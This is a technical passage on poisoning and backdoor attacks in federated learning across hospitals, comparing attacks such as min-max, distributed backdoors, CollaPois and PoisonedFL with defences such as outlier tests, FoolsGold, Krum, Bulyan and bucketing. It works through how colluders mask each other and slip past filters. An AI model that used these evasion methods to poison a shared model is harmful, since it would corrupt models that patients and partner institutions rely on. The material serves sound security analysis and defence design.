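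This advantage grows with the size of the model. Updates from two honest hospitals will differ at least slightly in most parameters, and these differences add up to a large distance, whereas colluders can agree on every parameter. For this reason, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made all false updates identical when they attacked Krum in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021).

Identical updates can also expose colluders. Fung and colleagues' FoolsGold defence reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. Colluders therefore have to make their updates similar enough to help against distance-based rules, but varied enough not to look like copies.

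The min-max attack, also from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, uses distance to find how far false updates can go. It starts from the mean $\bar\Delta$ of the honest updates that the colluders know and moves away from it in a chosen harmful direction $p$:

$$b = \bar\Delta + \gamma p$$

The attack uses the largest $\gamma$ for which the false update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

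$$\max_i \lVert b-\Delta_i\rVert \le \max_{i,j}\lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert$$

If a filter rejected the false update for being too far from another update, it would also have to reject a pair of honest updates for the same reason. The attackers do not need to know which rule the server uses.

To see why this usually allows a larger shift than *A Little Is Enough*, suppose that every honest update lies a distance $r$ from a common centre, each in a direction at right angles to the others. Any two honest updates are then $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. A false update in another direction at right angles to these can also lie a distance $r$ from the centre before it breaks the limit. The shift in *A Little Is Enough* has a length of about $zr$, which is 0.43$r$ for two colluders among five. The honest updates' differences from the centre partly cancel in an average, but the colluders' do not because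 they all point in the same direction.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the two attacks with 20% of clients colluding. In the results below, the server used a trimmed mean and the attackers did not know the honest updates. The losses are in percentage points.

| Data | Clients | Accuracy without attack | Loss from *A Little Is Enough* | Loss from min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, AlexNet model | 50 | 67.7% | 19.4 | 38.7 |
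| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG11 model | 50 | 75.5% | 24.2 | 33.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 80 | 92.0% | 1.9 | 26.8 |
| MNIST digits | 100 | 96.2% | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| FEMNIST handwriting | 60 a round, from 3,400 | 86.7% | 14.4 | 24.7 |

Min-max was not always the stronger attack. Against Krum on the AlexNet model, it lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 18.1 for *A Little Is Enough*. A stricter variant of min-max, which limits the sum of squared distances instead of the largest distance, lowered accuracy by 30.2 points.

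The same study also measured how much the attackers gained from seeing the honest updates. In the AlexNet test with a trimmed mean, this knowledge increased the accuracy lost to min-max only from 38.7 to 41.6 points. Ten colluders with randomly divided data could evidently estimate what they needed from their own updates. On the handwriting data, where each client is a different person, knowledge sometimes mattered far more. An attack designed for Krum lowered accuracy by 30.0 points when the attackers knew the honest updates and by 2.9 when they did not. Hospitals also differ from one another, so the handwriting result may be a better guide to how much weaker D and E's attack would be if they had to estimate the honest updates.

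When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made the clients' shares of the digits and shopping records less alike, every attack they tested still did more damage overall, because the rules were less able to separate false updates from unusual honest ones.

Pooling their data also let the colluders simulate a small federation and see which direction did the most harm before choosing $p$. In the digits example, 20 colluders could simulate 20 honest clients and four malicious ones, and the most damaging direction in the simulation was also the most damaging one in the full federation. D and E have only two institutions' data for such a simulation. They would also have only one pair of honest updates from which to estimate the largest distance between honest updates, and a lone attacker would have no pair.

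The attacks also did much more damage when every client took part in every round. When the server instead sampled ten of the 50 clients per round, the accuracy lost to min-max in the AlexNet test fell from 38.7 to 6.5 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attributed the weaker attacks to rounds in which few or no colluders took part.

### Dividing the work

Colluders can also send different updates that each contain part of the false change. In model replacement, if two hospitals each make half of the change to every parameter, each part is half as long as the whole, but the two parts are identical. If D changes one half of the parameters and E changes the other, their false changes don't overlap, which makes the hospitals harder to link. However, they have to send larger updates, because each part is then about 71% as long as the whole, assuming that the change is spread evenly over the parameters.

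A distributed backdoor divides the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor, among the attackers. Suppose the trigger is a mark made of two short lines in the corner of a scan. Hospital D trains on scans with one line and hospital E on scans with the other, and both label them as healthy. Neither hospital's update links the complete mark to the healthy label, but averaging combines the parts, and the finished model labels scans with the complete mark as healthy.

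Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023) developed this approach further in *Poisoning with Cerberus*. Their colluders tune the trigger together and limit how far each poisoned local model departs from a clean one. A trigger that the model can learn with small changes gives a filter less to detect. Lyu and colleagues tested the attack on three data sets against 13 defences and concluded that it remained a severe threat.

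Colluders can also divide the work according to the defences the server might use. Plain averaging is vulnerable to one enormous update, while a robust rule is more vulnerable to several modest ones. Baruch and colleagues suggested that colluders who don't know the rule could assign one member to attack plain averaging and have the rest send small coordinated shifts. A group of 12 would still have 11 members to send the shift, but a group of two would have only one, who would lose the advantage shown in the table of $z$ values.

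Özfatura and colleagues avoided that problem by putting both kinds of attack in every false update. One part makes larger changes to a small number of sensitive parameters, and the other makes slight changes that build up over time. The combination works against both rules that examine each parameter and rules that measure the distance between whole updates. In simulations, it reduced accuracy by up to 60% when clients had similar data, and training failed completely when their data differed. The attackers did not know the server's rule, but Özfatura and colleagues assumed that the attackers could compute the honest clients' updates, which hospitals D and E could only estimate.

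### Pulling towards the same model

A more recent attack uses differences between honest clients without requiring any knowledge of their updates. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, call it CollaPois. The colluders combine their data, add a trigger to some of it, and train one backdoored model $X$ before the attack begins. In each round, every participating colluder sends the difference between $X$ and the current shared model $w_t$, multiplied by a random number $\psi$ between zero and one:

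$$b = \psi\,(X-w_t)$$

The random number varies the length of the false updates, so they aren't exact copies. Unlike model replacement, the attack doesn't magnify the difference, so the shared model moves towards $X$ gradually. The false updates become shorter as it gets closer.

The speed depends on the attackers' share, which is 0.4 for D and E. If the honest updates cancel out and $\psi$ averages 0.5, then under plain averaging D and E close 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of the remaining distance in each round, and the model covers about 89% of the distance in ten rounds. With two colluders among 1,000 clients, the model would cover only about 1% in the same number of rounds. These figures ignore the honest clients' corrections, which are weak against a well-made backdoor.

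Heterogeneity helps the colluders because honest clients with different data pull the model in different directions, while the colluders all pull towards $X$. Lai and colleagues argue from theory and experiments that when clients' data is more diverse, the attack needs fewer colluders and they are harder to identify. In their main result, compromising 0.5% of clients created a backdoor for 15% of the honest clients, with a success rate above 70% for that group, even with robust training. One of their data sets, which contains sentiment-labelled text, has 5,600 clients, so 0.5% would be 28 clients.

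The 15% figure also shows that the damage was uneven. Lai and colleagues measured each client separately, partly because some federations give each client a version of the model adapted to its own data. Clients whose data resembled the colluders' data faced a higher risk. In the hospital example, a hospital with patients like D's or E's would be more exposed than one with a very different population, and an average over all hospitals could hide the difference.

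These experiments concern large federations in which the server samples clients, so they don't show how often two colluders among five would succeed. The two colluders would make up a much larger share of the participants, but the three honest updates may not cancel each other out as closely as hundreds would.

### Agreeing on a plan for the whole of training

Most of these attacks coordinate the colluders within a round, then calculate new false updates for the next. Xie and colleagues distinguish this from consistency across rounds, which their attack, PoisonedFL, achieves by fixing in advance whether each parameter should go up or down.

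Pushes move a parameter farther when they keep the same direction. A hundred pushes of equal size in one direction move it 100 steps. If the direction has a 10% chance of reversing after each round, the typical distance after 100 rounds is about 29 steps. With a 40% chance of reversal it is about 12, close to the 10 steps that random pushes would produce. These figures ignore the honest clients' corrections, which would reduce all of them.

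Keeping an attack consistent across rounds can matter more than knowing the honest clients' models. Xie and colleagues measured reversals on handwritten digits, with a trimmed mean as the defence and one sixth of the clients malicious. The older attack that faded after about a thousand rounds did so despite full knowledge of the honest clients' models in every round. PoisonedFL has no such knowledge, but across five data sets and eight defences it usually caused more errors than the older attacks did with it. In the remaining cases, PoisonedFL and some of the older attacks all reduced the model to random guessing.

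The colluders still need to choose the size of their updates. PoisonedFL estimates the size of honest updates from past versions of the shared model and the attackers' earlier updates. D and E would have both, so they would not have to exchange patient data or honest updates during training.

A fixed list of signs can also expose the colluders, because honest updates don't keep the same pattern throughout training. Xie and colleagues designed a detector that looked for this repetition, then adapted the attack to reverse a small random portion of the signs in each round. The reversals had little effect on the damage. If the colluders reverse 5% of the signs, for example, those cancel the effect of another 5%, so the attack keeps 90% of its progress.

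## Why do outlier tests fail when there are few clients?

An outlier test flags any update that lies unusually far from the rest. In its simplest form, the server takes one number from each update, such as its length or its value for one parameter, and scores each client by how many standard deviations its number lies from the mean. A common rule flags any score above 3. Statistics By Jim, a teaching website, puts the chance of a value this extreme under a bell curve at about 1 in 370, so the rule should rarely flag an honest client. But the server calculates the mean and standard deviation from the same few updates it is testing, and a false update distorts both.

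### A ceiling on the score

Suppose that hospitals A to D all send 0 and hospital E, attacking alone, sends a large number $a$. The mean is 0.2$a$ and the standard deviation is about 0.447$a$. E lies 0.8$a$ from the mean, so its score is 0.8/0.447, or 1.79. The score stays at 1.79 however large $a$ is, because E's distance from the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor.

No arrangement of five numbers gives a higher score. Shiffler (1988), in *Maximum Z Scores and Outliers*, showed that the largest possible score in a sample of $n$ values is

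$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The largest possible z-score is 1.79 with five clients and 2.85 with ten, and it first exceeds 3 with eleven. A rule that flags scores above 3 can therefore never flag anyone in a federation of ten or fewer, whatever the attacker sends. A cut-off of four standard deviations can flag a client only if there are at least 18 clients.

The ceiling is easy to overlook in real data. Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, studied more than 600,000 disk drives in backup servers, arranged in groups of 14. They scored each drive by how busy it was compared with the rest of its group. The scores stopped abruptly at 3.474, which is 13/√14, the ceiling for a group of 14, but the team that supplied the data attributed the cutoff to physical constraints.

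### How colluders hide one another

Two attackers lower the ceiling further. If A, B and C send 0 while D and E both send $a$, the mean is 0.4$a$ and the standard deviation is 0.548$a$. Each colluder is 0.6$a$ from the mean and scores 1.10. Statisticians call this masking. Each outlier pulls the mean towards the pair and widens the spread, which makes the other harder to detect. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces discussion of the problem to a 1974 text by Frank Hampel, one of the founders of robust statistics.

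The same thing happens when D and E take over the average by sending −0.65 each, while A, B and C send +0.08, +0.10 and +0.12. D and E each score 1.09, which is lower than the 1.26 that hospitals A and C scored in the honest round, when the five updates ran from +0.08 to +0.12. Any cut-off low enough to catch D and E replacing the model would also have flagged those two honest hospitals in that round.

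Chamness and Traylor worked out the general limit for $f$ outliers among $n$ values, where $f$ is less than half of $n$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(n-f)}{nf}}$$

The outliers reach the limit when they all have one value and the remaining clients all have another. The table gives the limit for one attacker, for two colluders, and for colluders who make up 40% of the clients.

| Clients | One attacker | Two colluders | 40% of clients collude |
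|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 2.92 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 6.93 | 4.85 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 22.3 | 1.22 |

Two colluders who submit identical updates cannot trigger the three-standard-deviation rule when there are fewer than 21 clients. Among 1,000 clients, they can be more than 22 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule would flag them long before they controlled the average.

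The last column barely changes, so masking depends mostly on the attackers' share of the clients. Identical colluders who make up 10% or more of the clients can never score above 3, even in a federation of thousands. In a small federation, two institutions are already a large share.

### Cut-offs that allow for sample size

A cut-off of 3 is too high for five clients. Grubbs' test uses the same score but adjusts the cut-off to the number of values. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives an example with eight measurements of a uranium isotope. Seven lie between 199 and 203, and the eighth is 245.57. The eighth scores 2.47, close to the maximum possible for eight values. The test flags it because the cut-off at the 5% level is 2.03.

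For five clients, NIST's formula gives a one-sided cut-off of 1.67. A lone attacker would exceed that at about five honest standard deviations from the honest mean. Two identical colluders can't exceed it, because neither can score more than 1.10. NIST says the test is for a single outlier and recommends other methods if there may be more.

One of these is the generalised extreme studentised deviate test. It removes the most extreme value, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and scores the rest again, up to a maximum number of suspected outliers. Once D is removed, it no longer masks E. With only four values left, however, the highest possible score is 1.50, and NIST's formula gives a cut-off of 1.48 at the 5% level. D and E have to be about ten standard deviations from the mean, both calculated from the honest values alone, before their scores pass the cut-off.

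The standard deviation of A, B and C's updates is 0.02, so D and E can each send −0.10 without detection. This lowers the mean from +0.10 to +0.02, cancelling four fifths of the round's progress.

### Measuring normal variation with three hospitals

Even a server that knew which hospitals were honest would have trouble setting a cut-off. If honest values follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from $m$ of them has a typical relative error of about

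$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(m-1)}}$$

The relative standard error of the estimated standard deviation is 50% for three hospitals and about 2% for 1,000 clients. With three hospitals, the estimate falls between 0.16 and 1.92 times the true value in 95% of cases. If the true standard deviation is 0.02, a cut-off meant to lie three standard deviations (0.06) from the mean could therefore be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.115 away.

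The error can also cause the test to flag honest clients. Suppose the server calculates the mean and standard deviation from three trusted hospitals, then tests a fourth honest one whose updates follow the same bell curve. The fourth hospital will fall more than three estimated standard deviations from the estimated mean about once in eight rounds, compared with once in 370 if the server knew the true mean and spread.

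A server could collect more measurements by tracking the same hospitals over many rounds. These would show how much each hospital's updates vary between rounds. They would be much less useful for estimating how much hospitals differ from each other, because there would still be only three hospitals.

### Tests based on the median

Outliers distort a mean far more easily than a median, so a better test measures distance from the median and replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To get the MAD, the server takes each value's distance from the median, and then the median of those distances. StatPoint's *Outlier Identification* (2005), a software manual, gives the resulting score as

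$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(x_i - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. The usual cut-off of 3.5 comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin's *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*.

This test resists masking. When D and E each send −0.65, the median of the five updates is A's +0.08 and the MAD is 0.04, so the colluders' updates score about 12 and the server rejects them. If they each send −0.12 instead, their updates score 3.4 and pass, and the mean is +0.01 instead of +0.10. The colluders can therefore still almost halt training, but they can no longer control the direction in which the model changes.

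The colluders can pass at up to about 11 honest standard deviations from the honest mean because they shift the median to the edge of the honest group and double the MAD. With two colluders in a federation of 1,000, the limit would be about 3.5. With 400 it would be about 11 again, so here too the effect depends on the colluders' share of the federation rather than their number.

The test stops working altogether when half the members collude. If two of four members collude, as they might in a federation the size of the Cancer AI Alliance, the median lies midway between the colluding pair and the honest pair. When the honest pair agree closely, all four members score about 0.67, however far apart the pairs are. If three of five collude and send identical updates, the MAD is zero and the honest hospitals are the outliers.

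Differences between honest hospitals can make the test fail well before that. Suppose that A, B and C send −0.10, +0.10 and +0.30, which add up to the same +0.30 as before. D and E again send −0.65 each and lower the parameter by 0.20. The median is now −0.10 and the MAD is 0.40, so the colluders' update easily passes with a score of 0.93, compared with 12 when the honest hospitals were similar.

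### Filters that look for groups

Another approach looks for a group of updates that agree and treats the rest as suspect. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* describes a similar method that Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1986 for ordinary statistical data. It fits a model to small subsets of the data using a technique that resists outliers, uses the fits to find possible outliers, and then checks each one individually. The approach depends on finding a subset without outliers.

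Any three of the five hospitals make a majority, even if two of them are D and E. If D and E both send +0.06, the tightest group of three is D, E and A, whose updates span 0.02, while those of A, B and C span 0.04. If the server keeps only the tightest group, it drops B and C, and the average is +0.067 instead of the +0.10 it would get from A, B and C.

The advantage is larger when a filter compares whole updates. Suppose again that the honest updates lie at right angles to one another, each a distance $r$ from a common centre. The three distances between A, B and C then add up to 4.24$r$. D and E are at distance zero from each other, so a group of D, E and one honest hospital has only two nonzero distances. The colluders can move up to 1.87$r$ from the centre, at right angles to the honest updates, before their group stops being the tightest.

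Clustering methods automate the search for groups. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two common kinds fail. The first, k-means, splits the updates into two clusters, and the server keeps the larger. It does this even when nobody is attacking, so the server discards honest updates. In the honest round, it would discard the updates from two of the five hospitals. If the colluders outnumber the honest clients, the server keeps the colluders' updates.

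The other kind of test looks for dense clusters and treats isolated updates as noise. It may therefore discard scattered honest updates and keep the colluders' tight cluster. The minimum cluster size is also hard to set with five hospitals. If it is two, D and E qualify as a cluster. If it is three, A, B and C may be too different to form one.

Zhang and colleagues' own method starts from a few clients that the server knows to be honest, and uses the distances between them to decide how close the members of a cluster should be. It requires at least two of these known clients, and assumes that they make up no more than half of all honest clients. Three honest hospitals are too few to meet both conditions.

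Outlier tests can work in small groups when there is only one bad client. Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*, measured each client's average distance from all the others after the second round of training. They repeated those two rounds five times and flagged any client whose distance was in the top tenth in at least four runs. A client with reversed labels was in the top tenth in all five runs, and a client with corrupted data was in four. Honest clients with unusual data were in the top tenth in at most two, so repeating the test evidently helps to separate persistent differences from chance.

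Pang and colleagues did not test colluders, who can mask each other when the score is an average distance. If D and E send identical updates, each is at distance zero from the other and distance $x$ from each of the three honest hospitals, so its average is 0.75$x$. If the honest hospitals are $y$ apart, their average is 0.5$x$ + 0.5$y$. An honest hospital therefore has the highest score unless $x$ is more than twice $y$. If the cut singles out one client per run, five runs also produce only five flags, but flagging both colluders four times would take eight. D and E could also avoid the test by training honestly for the first two rounds.

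### Penalising similarity

FoolsGold does the opposite of these filters and penalises clients whose updates are too similar. Fung and colleagues designed it for an attacker who joins a federation under many false identities, all working towards one goal. They reasoned that honest clients have different data, so their updates should vary more than the attacker's.

The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. For each pair of clients it then calculates the cosine similarity of the two sums, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. FoolsGold uses direction because an attacker can change an update's length without weakening the attack much. Using the sum over all rounds evens out the randomness of any single one. A client's initial weight is

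$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

where $H_i$ is the sum of client $i$'s updates. Before this calculation, a "pardoning" step protects honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker. If client $i$ resembles client $j$, but $j$ resembles some third client even more, the server scales down the similarity that counts against $i$. The server then divides all the weights by the largest one, so at least one client keeps full influence. A final step pushes the weights towards the extremes. With the default setting, anything below about 0.38 becomes 0 and anything above about 0.62 becomes 1.

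Suppose that D and E have a similarity of 0.95, while the highest similarity is 0.3 for A and B and 0.2 for C. D and E start with weights of 0.05. Dividing by C's starting weight of 0.8 raises these to about 0.06, and they are then reduced to 0. The three honest hospitals get full weight. Unlike most other filters, this one does not require the server to know how many colluders there are.

FoolsGold can't detect a lone attacker, because no other client's updates resemble the attacker's. In one test with a single attacker, on network intrusion records, it also wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggested combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, which removes a fixed number of the most distant updates and averages the rest. Set to remove one update, the combination withstood a lone attacker and a group of five at the same time. But Multi-Krum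 always removes the set number, so in a federation of five hospitals with no lone attacker, it could remove an honest hospital's update in every round. They also found that Multi-Krum on its own performed especially badly when clients had different data, because it removed varied honest updates and kept the more uniform false ones.

Two colluders are enough to disguise their similarity. D can add a random vector to its false update while E subtracts the same vector, and the two cancel in the average. If both start from the same false change and the added noise is at right angles to it, their similarity becomes

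$$\frac{1-z^2}{1+z^2}$$

where $z$ is the length of the noise relative to the false change. Noise 82% as long as the change reduces the similarity from 1 to 0.2. D and E have to keep using the same vector, because fresh noise in every round would average out in the sums.

Now suppose that A and B are large city hospitals with much the same patients and have a similarity of 0.8, while C, D and E are all at 0.2. The weights of A and B come to 0.25 after division and then drop to 0. Pardoning does not help them, because each is the other's closest match. This leaves C and the two colluders, D and E, who make up two thirds of the average. In a large federation, losing two honest clients would have little effect on the average.

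FoolsGold did better in Fung and colleagues' tests than in this unfavourable case. With ten honest clients, it still worked when they all had the same mix of data, because random sampling during training made their updates differ. To counter the noise trick, FoolsGold can compare only the parameters that most affect the model's output. On handwritten digits, the trick failed once the comparison was limited to fewer than a tenth of the parameters, but at a hundredth, honest clients began to look like colluders too. For deep networks, Fung and colleagues compared only the final layer and left the others to future work.

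Colluders can also calculate how similar their updates are to each other and send false updates only when the similarity is low, but this reduces their influence. Fung and colleagues estimated that, under a very strict similarity limit, the attack would need at least ten colluders for each honest client with opposing data. Two colluding hospitals could not meet that requirement, although an attacker with unlimited false identities could.

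### Why an unusual hospital looks like an attacker

Suppose nobody is attacking and hospital C treats mostly children, whose tumours look different on scans. The other four hospitals send +0.08, +0.10, +0.09 and +0.11, and C sends −0.05. C's ordinary score is 1.76, above the Grubbs cut-off of 1.67, and its median-based score is 9.4, so both tests flag C even though it is honest. Two colluders who replace the whole model score only 1.09 and pass Grubbs' test.

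The server can't inspect C's scans to rule out an attack, and watching C for longer wouldn't rule one out either, because its patients differ from the other hospitals' in every round. A federation with 1,000 hospitals might have dozens that treat children, and the similarity of their updates would make each one less suspicious. In a federation of five, C may be the only hospital that treats children. NIST advises against deleting an outlier without careful consideration if there is no reason to think it is an error.

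Expelling C also helps any colluders who remain. If D and E are colluding, their share rises from two fifths to half, at which point the median-based test can no longer flag them.

When the server excludes C, the direct loss is C's data. Two studies of accidental failures suggest how large this loss can be, because a hospital that the server excludes contributes as little as one whose connection has failed. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, trained image classifiers for 20 rounds with four to ten participants. In most tests, the participant with the most data took part in only two rounds. In the basic four-participant test on CIFAR-10, that participant held 41% of the images, including 81% of the deer and 82% of the frogs.

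The model's quality rose when this participant was present and fell back within a few rounds after it left. Quality recovered best when the participant returned for the last two rounds. If a filter let an unusual hospital through only occasionally, the model would therefore get little lasting benefit from that hospital's data.

Stricker and colleagues' 2026 study extended this to 30 rounds, four to eight participants, and six data sets that included census records, forest types and the output of solar farms. The effect depended on how much the missing data overlapped with the other participants' data. The loss was small for one of the solar data sets. When each participant had a class of data that no one else had, the timing of the missing participant's presence no longer mattered, because the others could not make up for its missing data. The missing participant could still use the finished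 model, but the model worked less well on that participant's data.

The damage can be hard to notice. In both studies the participants tested the model on their own records, so losing a participant also removed its test data. In one test on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of image, the number of test images fell from 4,311 to 1,850. Every class was still represented, and the measured quality hardly changed. When the participants' classes differed more, testing without the missing participant's data overstated the model's quality. A federation that excluded the children's hospital from both training and testing could see its measured accuracy rise and conclude that the filter was working.

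Excluding a participant does not always make the model worse. In one of the 2026 tests on CIFAR-10 with four participants, the model performed best without the participant whose data were most unusual. Stricker and colleagues had estimated each participant's contribution from its effect on the model's performance, and this participant had the lowest value. However, the estimate required test data on the server, which they considered unrealistic for many real federations. Without test data, the server can tell from the updates that C is different, but not whether its data are worth keeping.

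## How many colluders can robust aggregation withstand in a small federation?

An outlier test is used to choose which hospitals to include in the average, but a federation of five provides little data for that choice. Robust aggregation avoids the choice by having the server replace the mean with a formula whose result stays near the honest hospitals' mean whatever the colluders send, as long as there are few enough colluders.

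No aggregation rule works once half or more of the clients collude, unless the server has other information, such as its own trusted data. If two of four hospitals send +0.10 for a parameter and the other two send −0.10, the server cannot tell from these values which pair is honest. When fewer than half collude, the limit depends on the rule, and in a small federation the choice of rule can determine whether the server tolerates two colluders, one or none.

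### The median and the trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. Suppose that A, B and C send +0.08, +0.10 and +0.12, while D and E each send −0.65, which would bring a plain average down to −0.20. The server sorts the five values:

−0.65, −0.65, **+0.08**, +0.10, +0.12

The median is the third of the five sorted values, so the parameter rises by 0.08 when the colluding hospitals, D and E, send negative values. Sending −1,000 would not lower the median further, because only the order matters. If they send very large positive values instead, the median is +0.12. With three honest hospitals out of five, the median always stays within the range of the honest values. A third colluder would let the group set the median to any value, so withstanding $f$ colluders among $n$ participants requires $n \ge 2f+1$.

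The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The server has to choose $\hat f$, the number of values to remove at each end, which is also the number of colluders it is configured for. This leaves $n - 2\hat f$ values. If E attacks alone with −0.65 and D honestly sends +0.09, a server configured for one colluder removes E's −0.65 and C's +0.12. The average of the other three is +0.09, close to the honest mean of +0.0975.

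To tolerate two colluders among five clients, a server using the trimmed mean has to remove the two highest and two lowest values, which leaves only the median. With 100 clients and two colluders, it would still average 96 values. The trimmed mean needs the same honest majority as the median, but it discards much less honest data when the federation is large.

### Krum and Bulyan

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues designed, compares whole updates. The server scores each client's update by adding up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it. It then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others. With five hospitals ($n=5$) and one expected colluder ($f=1$), each score covers two neighbours. The table shows the scores when only E attacks.

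| Hospital | Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08 | D and B | 0.0005 |
| B | +0.10 | D and A | 0.0005 |
| C | +0.12 | B and D | 0.0013 |
| D | +0.09 | A and B | 0.0002 |
| E | −0.65 | A and D | 1.08 |

Krum picks D's update of +0.09, so the model learns nothing from the other three honest hospitals in that round. This is a serious drawback if their patients differ from D's.

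If the server prepares for two colluders, each score covers only one neighbour. D and E can then send identical updates, which are at distance zero from each other, and Krum will select one of them whatever its value. Krum's condition, $n \ge 2f+3$, prevents this by ensuring that every score covers at least $f+1$ neighbours. A colluder has only $f-1$ accomplices, so at least two of the distances in its score are to honest updates.

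Several recent papers analyse a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour and works for any $f$ below half the number of participants. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) defines it with plain distances instead of squared ones. Under that definition, D and E can no longer win with −0.65, because each score includes the distance to A, but they can still win with any value just above +0.04, which is half of what A sent.

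Krum also has a weakness that one-dimensional examples don't show. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest updates differ by 0.02 in each, so the distance between them is 20. A colluder could send an otherwise normal update with one parameter wrong by 5, and its distance from the others would rise only to about 20.6. Krum might well choose that update despite the large error.

Bulyan adds a second stage to prevent this:

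1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and repeats the process on the remaining updates until it has chosen $n-2f$ of them.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the chosen updates and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it.

Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$, where $n is the number of participants and $f$ is the expected number of colluders. This guarantees that the server averages at least three values for each parameter. With seven hospitals and one expected colluder, the server chooses five updates and averages three values for each parameter, whereas with five hospitals it would have only one value left to average.

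### Tolerated colluders by federation size

The three conditions give these limits. The trimmed mean has the same limit as the median if the server prepares for the right number.

| Clients | Median | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 49 | 48 | 24 |

Krum tolerates one fewer colluder than the median. This reduces the tolerated share from 49% to 48% with 100 clients, but from 40% to 20% with five. Bulyan gives no guarantee to a federation of six or fewer. In the nine-company drug network, Bulyan would tolerate one colluder but not two. The four-member Cancer AI Alliance could tolerate one colluder with the median and none with Krum or Bulyan.

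### Averaging small groups first

Most early robust rules relied on honest clients having similar data. Bucketing is meant to make honest updates more alike before the server applies such a rule. The server randomly divides the clients into small groups, or buckets, averages the updates in each bucket, and applies the median or another robust rule to the averages. The average of two hospitals' updates usually lies closer to the overall mean than either update does.

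The drawback is that one colluder can taint a whole bucket. Pairing five hospitals gives two pairs and a single hospital. If D and E land in the same pair, they taint only one bucket and the median is safe. This happens in one round in five on average, and in the other four they taint two buckets. If the buckets are A with D, B with E, and C alone, and both colluders send −0.65, the averages are −0.285, −0.275 and +0.12. The median is −0.275, and the colluders could push it as low as they liked by sending more negative numbers. Without buckets, the median would have been +0.08.

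Bucketing in pairs therefore cuts the median's tolerance in a federation of five from two colluders to one. In a federation of four, it leaves only two buckets, so the median tolerates no colluders. The limits for 7, 10, 20 and 100 clients fall to 1, 2, 4 and 24. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that bucketing in pairs lowers the breakdown point from 50% to 25%. Its experiments on handwritten digits with 20 clients matched this result. Rules with bucketing failed against more than four attackers, while the same rules without it withstood at least six.

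Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in general terms in *Fixing by Mixing*. Random grouping makes honest updates more alike on average, but a guarantee also has to cover the unlucky groupings, which are the majority in a federation of five.

### How close to the honest mean?

An aggregation rule that tolerates a given number of colluders limits the damage they can do, but the limit may be high. Suppose that honest participants A, B and C send −0.10, +0.10 and +0.30 for one parameter. Their mean is +0.10, but colluders D and E can force the median of all five values to −0.10 by sending large negative values. The result lies within the honest range, as the rule guarantees, but it moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

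*Fixing by Mixing* introduced a way to measure this, called $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. Let $F$ be the output of the rule, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be any group of $n-f$ clients, with mean update $\bar\Delta_{\mathcal H}$. The rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set of updates and every such group,

$$\lVert F-\bar\Delta_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert \Delta_i-\bar\Delta_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2$$

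The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance within the group. The inequality must hold for every group because the server cannot identify the honest one. The rule's error is then at most $\sqrt{\kappa}$ standard deviations of the honest updates, so a smaller $\kappa$ means a more accurate rule.

No rule can bring $\kappa$ below a certain value, and an example with a single parameter is enough to find that value. Suppose A, B and C send 0 while D and E send 1.

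- A, B and C may be the honest group. They agree exactly, so their variance is zero, the inequality allows no error, and the rule must return 0.
- A, D and E may equally be the honest group, with B and C colluding. Their mean is 2/3 and their variance is 2/9. The rule has returned 0, so its squared error is 4/9, twice the variance.

So $\kappa$ is at least 2. In general, $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1, and the rule must again return 0. A group of $n-f$ clients that includes everyone who sent 1 has a mean of $f/(n-f)$ and a variance of $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. The squared error divided by the variance gives

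$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With one colluder among five clients, the floor is 1/3, or an error of about 0.58 standard deviations. A second colluder raises the floor to 2, or 1.41 standard deviations. The formula depends only on the share of clients that collude, so 40 colluders among 100 clients also give a floor of 2, while two among 100 give only 0.02.

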